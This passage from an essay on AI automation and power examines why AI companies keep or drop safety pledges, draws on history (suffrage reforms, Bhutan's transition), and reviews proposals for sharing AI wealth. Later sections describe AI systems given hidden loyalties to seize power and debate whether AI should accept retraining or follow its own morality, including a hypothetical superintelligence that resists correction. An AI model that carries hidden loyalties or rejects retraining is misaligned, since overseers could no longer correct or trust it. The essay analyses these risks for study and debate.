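| OpenAI will give a safety team a fifth of its computing power | Slower work on products | Dropped quietly |
| Google will not build weapons | Contracts worth under 1% of revenue | Dropped in a public revision that did not mention it |
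| Anthropic will pause if its safety measures fall behind | Perhaps its place among the leaders | Revised openly |
| Anthropic's models will not run mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Perhaps billions in revenue | Kept when costly |
| A trust will choose most of Anthropic's board | Some of the founders' control | Kept, but untested |
| Anthropic's founders will give away 80% of their wealth | $112 billion, but no votes | Mostly not yet due |
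| Companies will monitor and audit their models | Very little | Cheap to keep |

Competition appears in nearly every explanation for a broken or weakened promise. Altman cited it for the profit cap, Hassabis and Manyika for weapons, Amodei for Gulf money and Kaplan for the safety policy. Each may have been right about his own company's position. But a company in a race can always give this reason, and each time one company acts on it, its rivals have a stronger case for doing the same. The reason would be more convincing from a company that also worked for rules binding all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for such rules, and in September 2026 OpenAI dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, but neither company has yet had to follow strict ones.

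Some critics go further and say these companies will keep any safety promise until it threatens their power, then find a reason to abandon it. Anthropic's two decisions of February 2026 are a good test of this view. The company gave up its promise to pause when a pause could have lost it its place among the leading developers, but it defied the Pentagon even though that carried the same risk. Before the outcome was known, some of the same critics said they would think better of Anthropic if it lost its military work at great cost and remained a leading developer.

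Two differences between the promises probably mattered. Most Americans already thought it wrong for the government to spy on them en masse, so breaking that promise would have been hard to excuse. There was no comparable norm against training a slightly more capable model. Anthropic's employees would also have known at once if Amodei had given in to Hegseth, whereas a company can fall behind on safety gradually. Anthropic needed those employees to build its models. A company whose research was done by AI could have refused the Pentagon just as firmly, but it could also have accepted the Pentagon's terms without worrying that employees might resign.

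## How a ruling group's values become lasting rules

Anthropic's leaders kept their word about surveillance partly because employees they needed would have punished them for breaking it. A ruling group that needed no employees would have to bind itself some other way, if it wanted to. People who want their values to last even if their own intentions change usually build them into institutions, which can keep shaping lives long after the founders die.

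### Constitutions, citizenship and property

The most direct way for a ruling group to make its values last is to write the founding rules. In 1787 the small American states insisted on equal votes in the Senate, and the framers added that no amendment could take away a state's equal vote without its consent. Virginia then had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware, and California now has more than sixty times as many as Wyoming, but each state still elects two senators. In the same article, the framers protected the slave trade only until 1808, and Congress banned slave imports as soon as the protection expired.

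A ruling group can also decide who counts as a member of society. In 1790 Congress allowed only free white immigrants to become citizens, and it did not remove the last racial bar until 1952. Such rules are hard to correct because the people they exclude can't vote on them. After full automation, citizenship might determine who receives any of the machines' output, much as it determines who benefits from oil in the Gulf states.

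Decisions about property can last just as long. South Korea redistributed half its farmland under a 1949 reform. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) attributes the reform to fear of communism. The country stayed fairly equal for decades, although it did not become a democracy until the late 1980s.

Rulers can't decide every case themselves, so they also need officials who think as they do. From the fourteenth century until 1905, most men who wanted a post in China's government had to master the Confucian classics as interpreted by Zhu Xi, a philosopher who died in 1200. The required texts changed little under successive emperors and dynasties.

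### What an economics course did to judges

The clearest measurement of how training affects officials comes from American courts. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began inviting federal judges to a two-week economics course at a beachside hotel, funded by business and conservative foundations. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended. The teachers included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson, but a regular instructor recalled that Manne gave the liberals topics on which they had little chance of persuading anyone.

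*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Courts assign cases roughly at random, so these judges heard similar disputes. The course was often full and took judges in the order they applied, which made it harder for a judge to attend just as his opinions were changing. The researchers left out judges who never attended because their decisions had been following a different trend.

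After the course, appeal judges voted against labour and environmental agencies 16–17 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted person to prison, and their sentences grew about 20% longer. Manne's course said little about criminal law, so the judges seem to have extended its reasoning about incentives to punishment. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant for drug crimes. Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs, liked to begin his lectures with that subject. Judges also used more economic language in their opinions at first, but this faded.

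The finding about agencies is weaker than the one about prison. Some judges had already begun voting that way in the three years before they attended, and the effect disappears when each case counts equally instead of each year of a judge's work. If the prison finding is right, a few donors who paid for hotel rooms changed how long thousands of people spent in prison.

Judges who took Manne's course could argue with their teachers or forget what they had learned, and more than half of their colleagues never attended. Every copy of an AI model gets the same training, so a ruling group that used AI as its judges, police and tax inspectors could put its values into all of them at once. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are early examples of documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave. The companies can still revise these documents easily because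 they replace their models every few months.

### Why a generous promise is hard to believe

A ruling group could use any of these methods to make its generosity permanent, but the people who depended on it would still wonder what would stop it from changing the rules again. In the earlier model, a ruler with a moral weight of 0.01 has to give 40 while he needs workers, but wants to give only 8 after automation. He could sincerely promise before automation to keep giving 40 and no longer want to afterwards.

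Rulers also die, and their heirs may care about other things. If each new ruler had a 90% chance of honouring the promise, the chance that seven in a row would honour it would be less than 50%.

In 1598 Henry IV of France granted Protestants freedom of worship in many places, in an edict he called perpetual and irrevocable. He also let them keep garrisons in fortified towns. His son's government took the fortresses away in 1629 but left the right to worship alone. Henry's grandson, Louis XIV, revoked the edict in 1685, and perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled the country. The Protestants' religious freedom had outlasted their ability to defend it by 56 years, and rights may decay in a similar way after automation.

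Being free to break promises can also hurt a ruler. If nobody believes a king, he can't calm a rebellion by offering reforms, even if he means them. He may therefore want a commitment device, which penalizes him for breaking his word or makes breaking it impossible.

### The vote as a promise

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that European elites had this problem in the nineteenth century and solved it by giving poorer men the vote. Payments alone would not have solved it, because the rich would have stopped paying whenever the poor could not organise a revolt.

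Suppose that in an economy of 100, the poor normally receive 30. They would receive 45 in a year when the rich paid as much tax as the state could collect, and 40 every year after a revolt. They value next year's income at 95% of this year's. If they can organise in a fraction q of years, the payments they can expect from the rich are worth as much to them as a steady income of

30 + 15(1 − 0.95(1 − q)).

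If the poor can organise every year, this comes to 45, and they have no reason to revolt. If they can organise only one year in five, it comes to 33.6, and they revolt. The rich can prevent a revolt by letting the poor vote, because the poor majority will then set the tax and receive 45 every year. With these numbers, the rich have to offer the vote whenever the poor can organise in fewer than about 65% of years.

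Well-organised workers may get money instead of votes. Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe, and its rulers created a welfare state while keeping most power for themselves until 1918. Britain's workers were less organised, and Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced the first of these reforms, he said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." British taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the proportion of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

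Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that elites extended the vote mainly because they had come to believe in equality. Enlightenment ideas had spread through Europe long before the German and Swedish elites gave way, and the timing of the reforms matched unrest more closely than it matched the spread of those ideas. They think British women were an exception and won the vote mostly because attitudes had changed. They suggest that values could decide the matter in that case because women's votes would not move much money from rich to poor. Elites in the earlier historical cases also followed their principles more readily when they had little to lose.

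Automation might reduce q to zero, because people who can strike or revolt today might never be able to again. Payments from the rich would then be worth only 30.75 a year in the example, so people would be wise to demand something more lasting, such as the vote, while they still could. In the model, nobody can take the vote back, but in practice elites sometimes have. France gave all men the vote after its revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850 and lost its republic to a coup the next year. Elsewhere, taking the vote away was risky because voters had parties and unions and could protest in large numbers. If machines could break up those protests, the vote might be as easy to take away as the payments.

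Keeping the vote would not guarantee people a large share of the wealth either. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy does not reliably reduce inequality.

### Sewers and swing voters

Lizzeri and Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) offers a rival account in which most of the elite want more voters even though nobody is threatening them. A politician with £1,000 to spend can offer 100 voters £10 each, which may be enough to win them over. With 10,000 voters he can offer only 10p each, so he would do better to spend the money on something they all use, such as a sewer. When few people can vote, the favours go to the wealthy voters who might switch sides, and the rest of the elite get little. If these neglected members are a majority of the elite, they gain from extending the vote, because favours then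 become a poor way to win elections.

Britain's cities badly needed sewers in the 1830s, when life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29. The cholera epidemic of 1831–32 killed 32,000 people in England, and disease spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for clean water, drains and paved roads, but spending on poor relief fell from a peak of 2% of national income to less than 1%. This pattern of spending counts against the idea that the early reforms were mainly a promise to redistribute, although Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolt may have helped bring them about.

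Their account is more encouraging about automation in one respect, because it relies on needs that rich and poor share. An elite that could catch an engineered virus from its neighbours would have a selfish reason to vaccinate them, but no reason to let them vote, since machines could build the sewers and distribute the vaccines without any politicians to bribe.

### How often democracy was an accident

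Both accounts assume that rulers chose democracy deliberately. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined 270 transitions towards democracy between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions of a transition and more than 2,000 sources. He called a ruler's choice a mistake if another feasible choice would have been more likely to achieve the ruler's aims. On average across the definitions, rulers' mistakes helped cause 74% of the transitions, while rulers chose democracy deliberately in 23%. Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation fitted about 5% of cases and Lizzeri and Persico's about 2%.

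The mistakes varied. General Pinochet of Chile called a referendum in 1988, sure he would win, and lost. Argentina's generals lost a war over the Falklands. Mikhail Gorbachev introduced reforms to strengthen Soviet communism, but they weakened it. In Guatemala in 1944, the official count gave the government's candidates about 4,000 more votes than people had cast, and disgusted officers overthrew the dictator.

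Treisman judged most of the cases himself, although an assistant who independently coded 14 of them largely agreed. A better choice is also easier to see in hindsight. He studied only successful transitions, so his figures don't measure how often rulers made similar mistakes and kept power. But even if he has exaggerated the role of error, far-sighted elites seem to have contributed less to democracy than either theory implies.

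Rulers' mistakes mattered because other people could exploit them. Popular protest preceded 75% to 84% of the transitions, and in about a quarter of cases the ruler had needlessly antagonised his own army or police. An AI adviser could have warned Pinochet that he would lose. A dictator with machine soldiers could also survive many errors that would once have brought him down, so the most common route out of dictatorship might largely disappear.

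### A king who gave up power

Occasionally a ruler gives up power on purpose. Penjore's *Causes and Conditions of Bhutan's Democratic Transition* describes how Jigme Singye Wangchuck, Bhutan's fourth king, did so over more than twenty years. In 1981 he set up district committees to plan development, and in 1991 he added more local ones. In 1998 he handed executive power to ministers elected by the National Assembly, which also regained the right to hold a vote of no confidence in him. He ordered the drafting of a constitution in 2001 and abdicated in favour of his son in 2006, and Bhutan elected its parliament in 2008. The fourth king explained that a king holds power by birth instead of merit, and that a country should not depend on one person.

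Penjore works for a Bhutanese research centre and plainly admires the king, but others also describe a reform that few people had asked for. ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore, describes democracy as a gift from the king that his ministers and subjects at first resisted. In the interview *Bhutan's Road to Democracy*, the first elected prime minister, Jigme Thinley, said people had been apprehensive because democracy was doing so badly elsewhere in South Asia. The academic Nitasha Kaul notes that the country held mock elections in 2007 to teach people how to vote.

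Besides making a promise, the king sent every household a draft constitution that allowed for his own impeachment, Time reported. By the time he left, elected local leaders and ministers had something to lose if a later king reversed the reforms.

The king's values continued to shape Bhutan's politics after he gave up power. Both parties in the country's first general election, in 2008, campaigned on Gross National Happiness, his own measure of progress, and the constitution requires Bhutan to keep at least 60% of its land under forest for all time. His family also kept the throne, while nearby Nepal abolished its monarchy the same year. He may have shared power to save his dynasty, although he had faced little pressure to do so.

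Many people who had lived under him had no part in the election. A 1985 law tightened the rules on citizenship, and in the early 1990s his government drove out or frightened away around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people from the south. Most were still in refugee camps in Nepal when Bhutan voted. He had therefore helped decide who belonged to the country before he let its people govern themselves.

### Devices for sharing AI's wealth

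Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, shares Drago and Laine's worry about elites who no longer need workers, and warns that such elites might dismantle twentieth-century reforms such as public education. He treats this as unlikely but catastrophic. A safeguard against it has to keep working after the elite has gained the power to break it.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. A company would sign a contract, while gigantic profits still looked unlikely, to give away part of them if they came. In one illustrative schedule, it would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with annual profits of $6 trillion would owe about $970 billion, or nearly $120 for each person alive.

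A court could enforce such a contract today by seizing the company's money. The company might still avoid paying by moving its profits to a firm that had not signed, or by renegotiating before the large payments fell due, much as OpenAI replaced its profit cap. After full automation, the court would also need police whom the company could not command. If the company's machines did the policing, enforcement would depend on the owners' willingness to honour the clause.

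Trusts and foundations can follow a founder's wishes for a very long time. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left a fortune for a school for poor, white, fatherless boys. The school excluded Black boys for more than a century, until lawsuits and months of picketing forced it to admit them in 1968. Courts had protected the racial restriction along with the rest of Girard's gift, and only courts could remove it while preserving the gift. A trust that owned shares in an AI company would also depend on courts. Its trustees could vote their shares and collect dividends only while the people who controlled the machines recognised the rights attached to those shares.

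Millions of people could instead share ownership, which would give them a reason to defend it at elections. Russia tried something like this in 1992, when the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry. Milanovic suggests stakes that people cannot sell, which would avoid that problem, but a government could still reduce the income from them.

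Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Public anger over it helped end his hopes of re-election. Voters may therefore protect a dividend better than the law that creates it, but automation could weaken voters as well.

### Machines that obey the law

All these measures share out money but do not change who controls force. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that a head of state or company could make AI systems loyal to himself, openly or through hidden instructions that the systems would pass on to later models. They want developers and governments to agree that AI must not help anyone seize power, to let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and to build military and government systems that follow the law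 instead of one person's orders.

An AI soldier of this kind could refuse to fire on a crowd, as some of the Tsar's soldiers did in 1917. It might be more dependable than they were, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But whoever was able to retrain it could remove its objections before giving the order. The safeguard therefore depends on dividing the power to change the system. If five independent bodies had to approve each change, and each had a 20% chance of approving a bad one, a bad change would pass only about once in 3,000 attempts. If the president appointed all five and they followed his wishes, the chance could be 20% again.

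Laws can also be unjust. An AI that obeyed the law in Virginia in 1850 would have returned runaway slaves. A ruling group that controlled the legislature could also change the law before using the machines. Davidson and his co-authors' proposal protects people best where elections and courts already work, so it matters a great deal whether governments adopt it before someone controls an automated army.

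### Moral AI or obedient AI

Slepnev would most like people to share power roughly equally. If that fails, he would prefer AI systems that act on good values of their own to systems that obey their owners. He expects obedient AI to merge with the companies, governments and rich people who control it, leaving everyone else at their mercy.

Davis objects that developers might fail to give an AI the right values. For example, a superintelligence that a company had trained never to write erotica might overgeneralize, decide that human sexuality is wrong, and remove it from everyone. People who noticed the error could retrain the AI if it accepted correction, but not if it trusted its own morality above theirs.

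Slepnev answers that obedience may be just as hard to define. An obedient AI must not manipulate the people who correct it, and a very powerful one may need as much moral judgement to recognise manipulation as to recognise what is good. A ruler could also use his AI to alter his own mind, then order changes to the AI that he would never have wanted before. Davis accepts that this is a serious problem for extremely powerful systems, but he thinks today's models can follow a simple rule against interfering with their own retraining. In the long run, he too wants AI to be moral.

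They disagree less than it seems, because an AI could accept retraining and still refuse to take part in a massacre. A soldier can likewise refuse an unlawful order without resisting dismissal. It is harder to decide who may do the retraining. Building a moral AI does not remove this problem, since somebody has to choose its first values. If the American founders had trained a superintelligence in 1787 and made it impossible to correct, it might have protected slavery permanently.

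Requiring that humans stay in charge is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a dictator with an obedient army of machines would meet the requirement. A rule that AI must answer to democratic processes would be more specific, since those involve everyone. But it still wouldn't settle what an AI should do if its owners or an elected president set those processes aside. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to prepare for that case.

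### Whether rulers would come to agree

If people did stay in control, those with power might improve their values by reflecting and arguing. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough for most of them to both reach the correct moral view and want to act on it. People who start from different intuitions may still disagree widely after careful reflection. A ruler may also understand what is right but prefer something else, and a better argument would not change that preference.

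They are more hopeful about bargaining. Suppose one ruler wants the finest coasts on Earth and another wants as many people as possible to live well in distant star systems. Each can give up what the other values more, so both can get most of what they want. A minority with good values could then achieve far more than its share of power would suggest.

But somebody in the group must already hold those values, and a single ruler would have nobody to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about threats. A ruler who learned that a colleague hated suffering could threaten to cause some unless the colleague gave him what he wanted, and if such threats worked, rulers would make more of them. People outside the group would have nothing to trade, so they would benefit only if a member chose to spend part of what he had on them. Bargaining can make slight generosity go further but can't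 replace it.

### How long early choices would last

Hitler's supporters spoke of a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted only twelve years. Rulers' plans have usually failed because the rulers died, their heirs disagreed, their subjects rebelled or a stronger state invaded. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could weaken several of these causes of change. AI systems could keep an exact record of what a constitution's drafters meant and go on enforcing it without ageing or changing their minds. Rulers might live much longer, or design successors who shared their views. New inventions would upset the existing order less often once most of the important ones had been made. The first settlers of a distant star system might also be able to defend it against later arrivals.

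A political order has an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if its risk of collapse stays below 0.07% a year. Venice remained a republic for about 1,100 years, but very few states have come close. Rivalry between AI-run states might keep the risk much higher. Even so, a small chance that an order becomes permanent is important, because it would affect everyone born afterwards.

Jefferson argued in 1789 that the living have no right to bind their descendants. Using mortality tables, he calculated that most of the adults who had made a constitution or law would be dead after 19 years, and concluded that it should expire then. A ruling group could follow his advice by setting an end date for its decisions about who owns other star systems or what values AI should have. But its guarantees to everyone else would have to continue without renewal. If a basic income expired after 19 years,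 the people who lived on it would have no power to make the group renew it, and by then the group might not want to.
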